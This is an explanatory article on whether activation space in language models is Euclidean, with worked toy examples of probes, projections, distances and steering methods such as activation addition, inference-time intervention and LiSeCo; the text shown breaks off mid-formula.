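# Euclidean distance and projection in language models: their use and limits in analysing and steering text

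## What are activations, and what does it take to measure the distance between them?

A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece of the text at each stage of processing. These lists are its activations. Within one model they all have the same length, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and four thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but where the arithmetic still works. Researchers call this space activation space.

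Much of the research on reading and controlling language models assumes that activation space is Euclidean, like the flat space of school geometry. Researchers represent a concept such as truthfulness or sentiment as a direction in that space. They detect the concept by measuring how far an activation lies along the direction, and they change what the model writes by pushing the activation along it while the model runs, which is called steering. The ideas of "how far" and "along" come from Euclidean geometry, and *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) objects that "there is little reason to expect this assumption to hold". The objection affects only the operations that use the assumption, and several common ones don't.

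### One prompt through a transformer

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave the prompt "Long live the" to LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. LLaMA-2 is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000. For each token, it looks up a stored vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, another transformer, has 96 layers.

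Each layer makes two additions to each token's vector. The attention block computes the first from the vectors of that token and all earlier ones, so it can carry information from one position to another. The feed-forward block computes the second from the token's own vector: it multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps like this, with x for the vector that enters the layer:

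x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Each block adds to the vector without overwriting what came before, so the vector is a running total of the embedding and every addition so far. Elhage and colleagues call this total the residual stream. Here, an activation is the state of that total for one token after one layer. The model looks up the same embedding wherever "the" occurs, so the vector for "the" starts with no information about monarchs. Attention has to bring in information from "Long live" at the other positions.

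After the last layer the model turns the final token's activation into predictions. It stores an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies that vector entry by entry with the last activation, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With λ for the last activation and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of token y:

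P(y) = exp(λ·γ(y)) / (sum of exp(λ·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

For "Long live the", LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first, then "King", "Queen" and "queen".

A toy model with two-number activations and a two-word vocabulary shows the whole route. Say the embedding of "the" is (1, 0), attention adds (0.5, 1) and the feed-forward block adds (0.5, 0). The last activation is (2, 1). If the unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "king" and (1, 0) for "queen", the scores are 3 and 2, and softmax gives "king" a probability of 0.73 and "queen" 0.27. (Real models also rescale activations before each block and before the final scoring. The toy skips this.)

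In the toy model, as in LLaMA-2, the logarithm of the odds of "king" over "queen" equals the difference between the two scores, so moving the last-layer activation in a given direction changes it in proportion to the distance moved. In the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt warns against expecting the same at earlier layers. When someone adds a vector to a middle-layer activation, every later block receives a changed input and computes a different addition through nonlinear functions, so the last activation does not simply shift by the added vector. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), theorems that start from the softmax formula cover the last layer but have not been shown to apply to the others.

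### The measurements, with two numbers each

Let a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 0). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so a·b = 3×6 + 4×0 = 18. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so a has length 5 and b has length 6. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Here a − b = (−3, 4), so the distance is 5.

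Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, here 18 / (5×6) = 0.6. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. It ignores length, so doubling a leaves it at 0.6. Projection measures how far one vector extends in the direction of another. The projection of a onto the direction of b is the dot product divided by the length of b, 18/6 = 3, or (3, 0) as a vector. Subtracting this vector from a leaves (0, 4), which is at right angles to b. Researchers use this subtraction to try to delete a concept from an activation.

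KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, instead of two activations. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by P's probabilities. For P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), that is 0.5×ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5×ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives 0.37, so KL divergence is not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions. KL divergence from P to Q grows large when Q gives a low probability to an outcome that P makes likely.

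The main use of KL divergence in steering is to measure side effects. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, record a model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences with and without steering and average the KL divergence between the two. They then compare steering directions at the same average divergence, so that no direction can score better merely by disturbing the model more.

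Moving an activation a greater Euclidean distance can produce a smaller KL divergence between the model's outputs. In the toy model, moving the last activation from (2, 1) to (7, 1), a distance of 5, leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because both scores rise by 5 and softmax depends only on their difference. Moving it from (2, 1) to (2, 3), a distance of 2, raises the probability of "king" from 0.73 to 0.95, a KL divergence of 0.27.

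### Linear structure and Euclidean structure

Vectors in activation space can be added together and multiplied by numbers. Mathematicians call this linear structure, and it is enough to take averages, define straight lines and tell whether two lines are parallel, without any way to measure length. For example, we can calculate that the midpoint of a and b is (4.5, 2) without knowing how long either vector is.

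Measuring length and angle also requires an inner product, which is a rule that assigns a number to every pair of vectors. The rule must be symmetric and linear in each vector, and it must give a positive number when any nonzero vector is paired with itself. The dot product is one such rule. Another is ⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ + 3a₂b₂, which counts the second entry three times. Under this second rule, the length of (3, 4) is about 7.5 instead of 5, and its cosine with (6, 0) is about 0.4 instead of 0.6. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles under the dot product, no longer are, since their inner product is now 1 − 3 = −2. The midpoint of (3, 4) and (6, 0) is still (4.5, 2), because finding it doesn't require an inner product.

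A statement like "these two concepts are orthogonal in the model" is incomplete unless it specifies the inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch make this point about similarity and projection in general, and add that training a model does not determine a unique inner product. In this literature, "Euclidean" nearly always refers to the plain dot product, computed on the numbers as the model stores them.

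A metric, in the sense used for curved spaces, is more general still because it lets the inner product change from point to point. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes steering in these terms. The metric gives the length of each small step, and the length of a path is the sum of these lengths. With the Euclidean metric, a step of (0.1, 0) has length 0.1 everywhere, and the shortest path between two activations is a straight line. With another metric, the same step could have length 0.1 near one activation and 0.3 near another, and the shortest path could be curved.

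### A probe is a function, a difference in means is a step

A probe is a linear function that reads a concept off an activation. It consists of a list of weights w, and its score for an activation h is w·h, usually plus a constant. The weights define a function from activations to numbers rather than an arrow in activation space, even though w has as many entries as h and a computer stores both in the same way. Computing w·h applies this function to h, so reading a probe takes no inner product, although the formula looks like a dot product between two arrows. The same is true of unembedding vectors, which turn the last activation into token scores.

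A probe divides activation space into parallel sheets, and all the points on a sheet have the same score. With w = (1, 1), the points (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (12, −10) all score 2, so moving from (0, 0) to any of them raises the score to 2. It is sensible to take the smallest such step, but which step is smallest depends on the inner product. Under the dot product it is (1, 1), a multiple of w, and this is the unstated justification for adding a probe's weights to an activation. Under an inner product that counts the second entry three times, the smallest step is (1.5, 0.5), which has a squared length of 3, compared with 4 for (1, 1). Park, Nief and colleagues call the usual practice of adding the weights a "type mismatch", valid only if the geometry is Euclidean.

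The mismatch appears when we carry directions from one model to another. Suppose a second model stores the same information as the first but with the first entry doubled. A step of (1, 1) in the first model becomes (2, 1) in the second, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. Sadeghi and Becker face this problem with real models from three families. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and a second map back. They convert steps with the first map and probes with the transpose of the second. As a control, they also try maps constrained to preserve Euclidean lengths and angles, for which the two rules give the same vector.

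A difference in means is the average activation on texts with a trait minus the average on texts without it. Computing it doesn't require an inner product, because averaging points gives another point and subtracting one point from another gives the step between them.

A good probe can point in a different direction from the difference in means. Suppose the first entry of an activation holds the concept plus some noise, and the second holds only the same noise. The perfect probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise, while the difference in means is (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights to the activation would also lower the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this as a reason for building directions from class means. It adds the practical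 reason that differences in means depend less on which part of the data is used. Across directions built from different parts of the data, the least similar pair had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 for differences in means and 0.82 to 0.84 for probes.

The formula behind the example is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, which gives the weights of the best linear classifier for two groups with the same bell-shaped spread. Here Δμ is the difference between the group means, and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how activations vary within each group. The formula turns a step, Δμ, into a probe, w, using the inner product defined by Σ⁻¹. With the ordinary dot product, the probe would be Δμ itself.

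Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions running from a version of this classifier to the plain difference in means, for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 cases, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best, and the best directions for steering tended to lie nearer the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark reported an early version of this result in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They took truth directions from statements about cities and used them to make LLaMA-2 treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (as convincing as a true statement), the difference in means reached 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and a standard trained probe reached 0.13, though the two classified such statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the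 scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so a probe's direction can steer poorly but doesn't always.

| Operation | Needs an inner product? |
|---|---|
| Average several activations | No |
| Add a difference in means | No, if the strength is a fixed multiplier |
| Add a probe's weights | Yes, to turn the function into a step |
| Take a cosine similarity | Yes |
| Remove a projection | Yes, if one direction is all there is |
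| Compare distances | Yes, except along a single line |

Two of these entries need qualifying. Sadeghi and Becker scale their steering vectors to the length of the activation they modify. This is a convenient way to set the strength, but it means that even steering with a difference in means uses Euclidean length. Removing a projection needs an inner product because it uses the same direction both to measure how much of the concept is present and to subtract it. A researcher who has both a probe w and a separate step v can instead subtract v × (w·h)/(w·v) from the activation h, which brings the probe's score to zero (leaving aside any constant) without measuring any length or angle.

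## Why are distance and projection thought to reflect meaning?

The idea that arithmetic on vectors can track meaning is older than the transformer. In the early 2010s, researchers trained small neural networks to predict words from the words around them and kept the vector learned for each word. Words with similar uses had vectors close together, and the differences between vectors also followed a pattern. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) gave a now-famous example in which subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" produces a vector closest to the one for "Queen".

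This example combines two claims. The first, about addition, is that the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The second, about distance, is that the right answer is the word nearest to the point reached by adding the man-to-woman step to "king". An analogy test checks both at once, so we can't tell from a good score how much each contributed.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that even good scores can be misleading. The vectors for "scream" and "screaming" are likely to be close together, so the step between them is short. If we add a short step to another verb, we land near that verb, so the nearest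 word may be the right answer merely because it is the verb's neighbour, and the direction of the step hardly matters.

*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) works out when "king" − "man" + "woman" should give a vector close to "queen". Roughly the same words have to occur around the pair "king" and "woman" as around the pair "man" and "queen". The difference between the resulting vector and "queen" is then the sum of three errors, one from the imperfect match between the pairs and two from statistical dependence between the words within them.

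Projection has been used to measure degree. *Semantic projection*, a 2018 study of word vectors, drew a line between the two ends of a scale, such as small and large, and projected the vectors for things in a category onto it. Across 52 combinations of category and scale, the median correlation between positions on the line and human ratings was 0.47. That is a moderate correlation, but nobody had trained the vectors to match the ratings.

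### Three readings of one hypothesis

For language models, the same idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, under which high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Park and colleagues distinguished three meanings of the term.

On the subspace reading, a concept is a direction shared by many pairs of words. The step from "man" to "woman" should be parallel to the step from "king" to "queen" and to the steps between all similar pairs, so a direction computed from some pairs should also fit pairs that were left out. Park and colleagues found this for 26 of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors, using an inner product other than the dot product. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

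Under the measurement interpretation, a linear probe can measure the concept, so a single list of weights should give the right answer on texts that were not used to fit it. Under the intervention interpretation, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone. For example, adding a male-to-female vector should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". Park and colleagues observed this at LLaMA-2's last layer, and Marks and Tegmark's experiments with truth directions support a looser version at earlier layers.

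At the last layer, the softmax formula connects the subspace, probe and steering readings without requiring an inner product. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), where λ is the activation and γ gives the unembedding vectors. If the subspace reading holds, the difference in unembedding vectors for every male–female pair is a positive multiple of one vector g. We can then use g as a probe, because λ·g measures gender for all of these pairs. Adding a step v to the activation changes each pair's log-odds by a positive multiple of v·g. The step therefore favours the female words if v·g is positive, and it doesn't change capitalisation if its dot product with the capitalisation vector is zero.

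A probe fitted to data may differ from g. If the French texts in the data were mostly about men, a probe for gender could learn to detect French instead and still score well on similar data.

### Evidence from probes and word ratings

How well a linear probe recovers a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers fitted linear probes to the activations of a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, to recover the state of the board. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for black against white discs reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The two descriptions hold the same information if we know whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear function can't make that switch.

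Gurnee and Tegmark probed for continuous quantities in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places and of dated items such as books through LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the activation on the last token of each name at every layer. They then fitted linear probes, which are linear functions of the activations, to predict latitude and longitude, or time. Lee and colleagues report that the predictions improved with depth until about halfway through the network and then levelled off. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused these data, with 29,503 songs, books and films and 17,381 places in the United States, half of them held back for testing. It fitted linear probes for several functions of the release date and used them to trace a curve through the activations. A linear probe can therefore recover the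 year even if the years don't lie along a straight line.

Studies of this kind use Euclidean length when fitting the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression, which minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such a penalty ties the fitted probe to Euclidean geometry. If we doubled one entry of every activation and halved the matching weight, the scores would stay the same but the penalty would change, so the method could choose a different probe.

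A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the output changes. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, both probed and changed vectors. They started from a survey in which 1,750 people rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, and kept 301 words and 28 scales. In Google's Gemma 3 models, they built a direction for each scale from ten pairs of antonyms by subtracting one embedding from the other in each pair, scaling each difference to length one and averaging the results. A word's score on a scale was the cosine similarity between its embedding and that scale's direction. These scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

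The more strongly people's ratings on two scales were correlated, the higher the cosine similarity between the two directions tended to be (correlation 0.76). Kozlowski and colleagues then moved a word's embedding along one scale by 35% of its length, restored its original length and asked the model about the word on other scales. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Such side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the scales, reaching about 10 percentage points for the closest pairs in the smallest model.

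This is unusually direct evidence for Euclidean geometry, because the plain cosine predicted the model's behaviour. Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns. However, the study concerns token embeddings, which a model looks up before processing any context. The same relationship might not hold in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

### Why next-token training could produce directions

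None of these findings explains why a network that learns to predict the next token would store concepts as directions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proposed an explanation based on a very simplified setting. Every concept is a yes-or-no variable, such as royal or female, and each combination of values has its own token. A context determines some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The probabilities of the next token depend only on the concepts that the context determines. The model has no layers or attention. It has one adjustable vector for each context and one for each token, and softmax turns their dot products into probabilities.

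If gender is independent of every other concept, the odds of female over male are the same in every context that leaves gender open. A model that has learned these odds must then give "queen" over "king" the same log-odds as "woman" over "man" in all such contexts. These log-odds are the dot product of the context's vector with the difference between the two token vectors. The "queen"-"king" and "woman"-"man" differences therefore have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so they are identical except in directions at right angles to all of those vectors.

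Jiang and colleagues call their condition of equal odds stringent. In real text, the odds of "she" over "he" are different after a sentence about a nurse and after one about a bishop. Their other argument doesn't need this condition. It relies on gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly changing its numbers in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

After a context that establishes gender as female, "king" should have a probability of zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training can always reduce the error a little by raising the score of "queen" further above that of "king". After a context that establishes gender as male, training does the reverse. This is equivalent to training a classifier to separate the two contexts, with the difference between the token vectors as its weights. Earlier research proved that gradient descent on such a problem converges to the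 direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. The same two contexts also distinguish "man" from "woman", so the difference between their vectors converges to the same direction as the difference between those of "king" and "queen", and the cosine similarity between the two differences approaches 1.

That proof keeps the context vectors fixed. If they are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles with equal lengths, the difference between the two context vectors also converges to this direction. The vector that changes gender then aligns with the function that measures it, under the ordinary dot product. Researchers assume this alignment when they use one vector both to measure a concept and to change it, but softmax alone gives no reason to expect it. Gradient descent can favour the dot product because the direction of steepest descent depends on how the length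 of a step is measured, and standard gradient descent uses Euclidean length.

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations with three to seven concepts, the steps for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. The pattern also held when they left out some contexts. They also compared LLaMA-2's activations for sentences from books and their translations. The average step from French to Spanish activations aligned better with the matching step between word vectors than with steps for unrelated concepts, though the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

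The theory makes linear directions at the last layer less surprising, but it is far from proving that transformers have them. The gradient descent result covers an isolated part of the training problem, with one concept and a simplified error function. The simulated models also placed different concepts almost at right angles, even when they were statistically dependent. But in Gemma's embeddings, many pairs of scales had cosine similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, in a pattern that matched human judgements.

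The best experimental evidence comes from the middle layers, which the theory doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues found that studies of activations usually report the clearest linear structure and the strongest steering there, and they list the reason as an open problem. Linear structure may also depend on how often facts appear in the training data. In experiments that they review, a linear function could turn a country's activation into its capital's, but not a company's into its chief executive's. Linear relations emerged when the two names often occurred together in the training data.

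### What counts against the hypothesis

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on which version is meant. In his 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are.

The strong version has clear counterexamples. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found days of the week arranged in a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. Lee and colleagues list other counterexamples, including spirals for numbers in addition problems and, in an older type of network, concentric layers for a token's position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but concludes that directions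 approximate some concepts well over a useful range.

The weak version, by contrast, can't be refuted by any counterexample, because it claims only that "some" features are linear, and its defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose to test one claim at a time. A researcher names the model, layer, feature and dataset, and sets an acceptable error. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some linear function predicts it within that error. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which requires an intervention that changes the output in the expected way. By this standard, the Othello result establishes that "my disc" is linearly represented at the fourth layer for the games tested, but it doesn't support another researcher's claim about a sentiment vector.

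### From directions to amounts and distances

Even where a concept passes this test, it doesn't follow that a projection gives its amount or that a short distance means similar content. Yao and colleagues observe that none of the usual forms of the hypothesis requires an inner product, while much of the evidence for them consists of cosines, lengths and distances. Each everyday claim needs something different:

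| Claim | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Adding v turns "king" into "queen" | The subspace reading |
| Adding v makes the output more female and changes nothing unrelated | The intervention reading |
| w·h tells us whether the text is about a woman | The measurement reading |
| The projection of h onto v is the amount of the concept | An activation that is a sum of concept vectors, with v at right angles to the others |
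| Nearby activations mean similar things | A distance that counts differences in meaning and little else |

The claim about amounts draws on an additive version of the hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), describe it as the idea that a layer holds a weighted sum of feature vectors. The weights could plausibly be the amounts, but projection recovers them only under a further condition.

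Suppose the vector for kindness is (1, 0) and the vector for beauty is (0.6, 0.8), so that both have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.6. An activation with five units of beauty and no kindness is (3, 4). Its projection onto the kindness vector is 3, so we would report three units of kindness when there are none. The probe (1, −0.75) gives the right answer, 0, because it cancels beauty's contribution. The projection would give the right answer only if the two vectors were at right angles, and the vectors for related scales in Gemma were not. The projection still correctly ranks activations that differ only in kindness, because the error from beauty is the same for all of them.

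A linear probe may not be able to isolate a concept when a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. If three concept vectors lie in the same plane, no linear function can respond to one and ignore the other two. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng therefore treat linear storage and linear readout as separate assumptions. They prove that the number of features a layer can hold under both assumptions can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, though nonlinear readout allows more. So linear readout can still work when features outnumber dimensions, but its weights needn't match the vectors that the model adds together.

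None of the three readings directly supports the claim about distance, though the measurement reading supports it at very short range. A probe's scores for two activations differ by at most the distance between the activations times the length of the probe's weight vector, so every probe with moderate weights will give nearly equal scores to two activations that are nearly identical.

Over longer ranges, the choice of inner product can change which activation is nearest. With the dot product, (0, 2) is nearer to (0, 0) than (3, 0) is. If the inner product gives the second entry three times the weight, the distances become about 3.5 and 3, so (3, 0) is nearer. Both sets of distances are compatible with the same probes and steering vectors.

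*Semantic projection*, the word-vector study of scales, compared projection with distance directly. When it replaced the line between the two ends of a scale with the vector for one end alone, the median correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.18 for the "more" end and to 0 for the "less" end. Euclidean and cosine distance to either end did even worse. This is probably because a word can be near "large" by sharing a topic or style with it, and subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" removes much of what the two have in common.

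Defenders of Euclidean distance can reply that training produces one particular set of numbers, and that the distances between them are facts about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say researchers must show that the geometry is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. The results of Kozlowski and colleagues are a start, since cosine similarity predicted side effects in three separately trained families of models. But these results concern the angles between directions in token embeddings, and don't establish that the distance between two activations measures a difference in meaning.

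## Which Euclidean measurements are used to steer text, and how?

Nearly all steering methods move an activation in a straight line. They differ in the direction and length of the move, and in whether they measure the activation first. A method can skip this measurement if it adds the same vector every time, but it needs a projection or a distance to compute a separate step for each activation. These are nearly always calculated with the standard dot product.

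One small example is enough to work through every method. Let h = (3, 4) be an activation, and suppose positive sentiment lies along the unit vector s = (1, 0). The projection of h onto s is 3. Suppose also that a probe with weights w = (1, 1) distinguishes English from Spanish, scoring English higher. Its score for h is 7.

### Adding a fixed vector

Additive steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

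where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. With v = s and α = 5, the activation (3, 4) becomes (8, 4). The step is the same for every activation, so (10, 4), which was already strongly positive, becomes (15, 4). Addition also changes an activation's length, here from 5 to about 8.9, and some other methods rotate the activation instead to keep its length the same.

In activation addition, an early version of this method, the vector comes from a single pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used "Love" and "Hate", among other pairs. They padded the prompts to the same number of tokens, ran each through the model and recorded the activations at one layer. They then subtracted one set from the other, token by token, giving one vector for each position. They multiplied these vectors by a chosen strength and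 added them to the activations of a user's prompt at the same layer. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Subtracting the activations of a single pair of prompts also captures unintended differences, such as how "Love" and "Hate" are spelled and how common they are. Contrastive activation addition reduces this problem by averaging over many pairs. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, researchers record activations at the last token of each text, average the differences between paired texts, and add the result at every token position while the model generates. If all pairs have equal weight, this average equals the difference in means. The method doesn't need much data. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 texts that show the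 concept and 50 that don't.

The choice of comparison texts affects the vector's direction as well as its length. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes between subtracting the average activation for negative texts from the positive average and subtracting the average for texts without the attribute. Suppose the average activation is (6, 1) for positive reviews, (−4, 1) for negative reviews and (1, 3) for neutral ones. The positive-minus-negative vector is (10, 0), and the positive-minus-neutral vector is (5, −2). Both are valid difference-in-means vectors for "positive sentiment", but adding the second to an activation also lowers the activation's second entry.

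### Steering inside attention heads

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models answer more truthfully, also adds fixed vectors, but earlier in the computation. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head produces a vector with fewer dimensions than the activation, and a matrix combines the heads' vectors into the block's addition to the residual stream.

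To set up ITI, researchers run true and false answers through the model and record every attention head's vector. They train a linear probe on each head, keep the K heads whose probes best separate true from false, and choose a direction u for each. While the model writes, they replace the vector z of each selected head with z + αu. Papers describe the choice of u differently. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, u is the difference in means between true and false examples, and the probes are used only to select heads. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) take u from the probe itself. These directions can differ, and only the probe's requires an inner product, because the probe's weights define a linear function of z that must be converted into a vector before it can be added to z.

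That inner product is the dot product on the head's vector, which can differ from the dot product on the activation. For example, if the output matrix leaves the first entry of the head's vector unchanged and triples the second, a step of (1, 1) in the head becomes (1, 3) in the residual stream. The shortest step in the head that raises a probe's score by a given amount may therefore not be the shortest in the residual stream, and the method does not determine which length matters.

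### Setting the projection

Instead of adding a fixed amount, we can decide where an activation should end up. Removing a projection sets it to zero:

h′ = h − (s·h)s

For h = (3, 4) this gives (0, 4), and every other activation also gets a projection of 0 onto s. However, a projection of 0 need not mean neutral, because the position of zero depends on the numbers the model happens to store. If activations for neutral reviews have an average projection of 2, setting the projection to 0 moves a text towards the negative side.

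It is therefore natural to let the researcher choose the target, t:

h′ = h + (t − s·h)s

With t = 2, h becomes (2, 4), and with t = 8 it becomes (8, 4), the same result as adding 5s. But t = 8 also changes (10, 4) to (8, 4), which makes a positive text slightly less positive. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing an activation only if its projection is below a threshold.

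To find a direction for compassion, for example, they had a model answer 50 emotionally difficult messages twice, once compassionately and once dismissively. They averaged the activations over each response and trained a logistic regression classifier, a kind of probe, to separate the two groups. They used the classifier's weights, rescaled to length one, as the direction and its decision boundary as the threshold. They set the target at the average projection of the compassionate responses plus a multiple of the spread of those projections. The direction closely matched the difference in means, so the choice between the two methods mattered little here.

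Herbster and colleagues also tried reflecting activations across the threshold m:

h′ = h + 2α(m − s·h)s, if s·h is below m

With m = 5 and α = 1, h = (3, 4) becomes (7, 4), moving from 2 below the threshold to 2 above it. An activation with a projection of 4.9 hardly moves, while one with a projection of −1 moves to 11, so activations that start furthest below the threshold finish furthest above it. The step size therefore depends on Euclidean distance from the boundary, on the assumption that a greater distance means a more dismissive text.

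### The shortest step to a given score

Most of these formulas solve the same problem. A linear function with weights w gives h the score w·h, and we want to find the smallest change to h, measured by Euclidean length, that makes the score equal c.

Call the change δ. The new score is w·(h + δ), so δ has to satisfy w·δ = c − w·h. We can split any δ into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles has no effect on the score, because its dot product with w is zero, but it makes δ longer. The shortest δ therefore has no such part and equals kw for some number k. Substituting this into the condition gives k|w|² = c − w·h, and so

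h′ = h + ((c − w·h)/|w|²)w

The step has length |c − w·h|/|w|. Lowering the English score of (3, 4) from 7 to 5 requires k = (5 − 7)/2 = −1, which gives h′ = (2, 3) and a step of length 1.41. Changing only the first entry, to reach (1, 4), also lowers the score to 5, but that step has length 2.

Replacing w with s, which has length one, produces the projection formulas:

| Method | What it sets | Target score c | Result for (3, 4) |
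|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5s | Projection onto s | Current projection plus 5 | (8, 4) |
| Remove the projection | Projection onto s | 0 | (0, 4) |
| Target projection of 8, threshold 5 | Projection onto s | 8, if now below 5 | (8, 4) |
| Reflect at 5 | Projection onto s | 10 minus current projection, if now below 5 | (7, 4) |
| Upper limit of 5 on the probe | Score w·h | 5, if now above 5 | (2, 3) |

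Additive steering fits this scheme only loosely. Adding any vector is the shortest way to raise the projection onto that vector, so calling it the shortest step is informative only if we have a separate reason to care about that projection. For instance, adding a difference in means isn't the shortest way to raise a probe's score unless the difference is parallel to the probe's weight vector.

As before, which step is shortest depends on the inner product. If it weights the second entry three times as heavily as the first, the activation moves to (1.5, 3.5) instead of (2, 3). One could also choose the step that changes the model's other predictions least, regardless of its length.

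The usual argument for a short step is that it should preserve everything else about the text. In *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) give a more specific argument for steering language, citing a hypothesis that the activation for an English sentence is more similar to that of its Spanish translation than to that of an unrelated Spanish sentence. If so, the nearest point in the Spanish region should keep the sentence's meaning. This assumes that nearby activations mean similar things, a claim with less support than the claim that concepts have directions. The hypothesis also concerns activations from real sentences, but the nearest point on the Spanish side of a probe's boundary might not be the activation of any sentence.

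### LiSeCo: a limit on the probe's score

*LiSeCo* (Linear Semantic Control; Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2026) builds a complete steering method on the shortest step, developing a framework that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024. The user sets a range of acceptable scores for an attribute, such as a probability of English no higher than 0.01, and the method keeps the activations' scores within that range.

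Before any steering, the researchers train a probe at each layer to predict the attribute from the last token's activation. The probe computes w·h and converts it to a probability p with the function 1/(1 + exp(−w·h)). When the model writes, the method evaluates the probe after each chosen layer. If the probability is acceptable, it does nothing. If the probability is above the limit p, it adds

θ = ((ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·h)/|w|²)w

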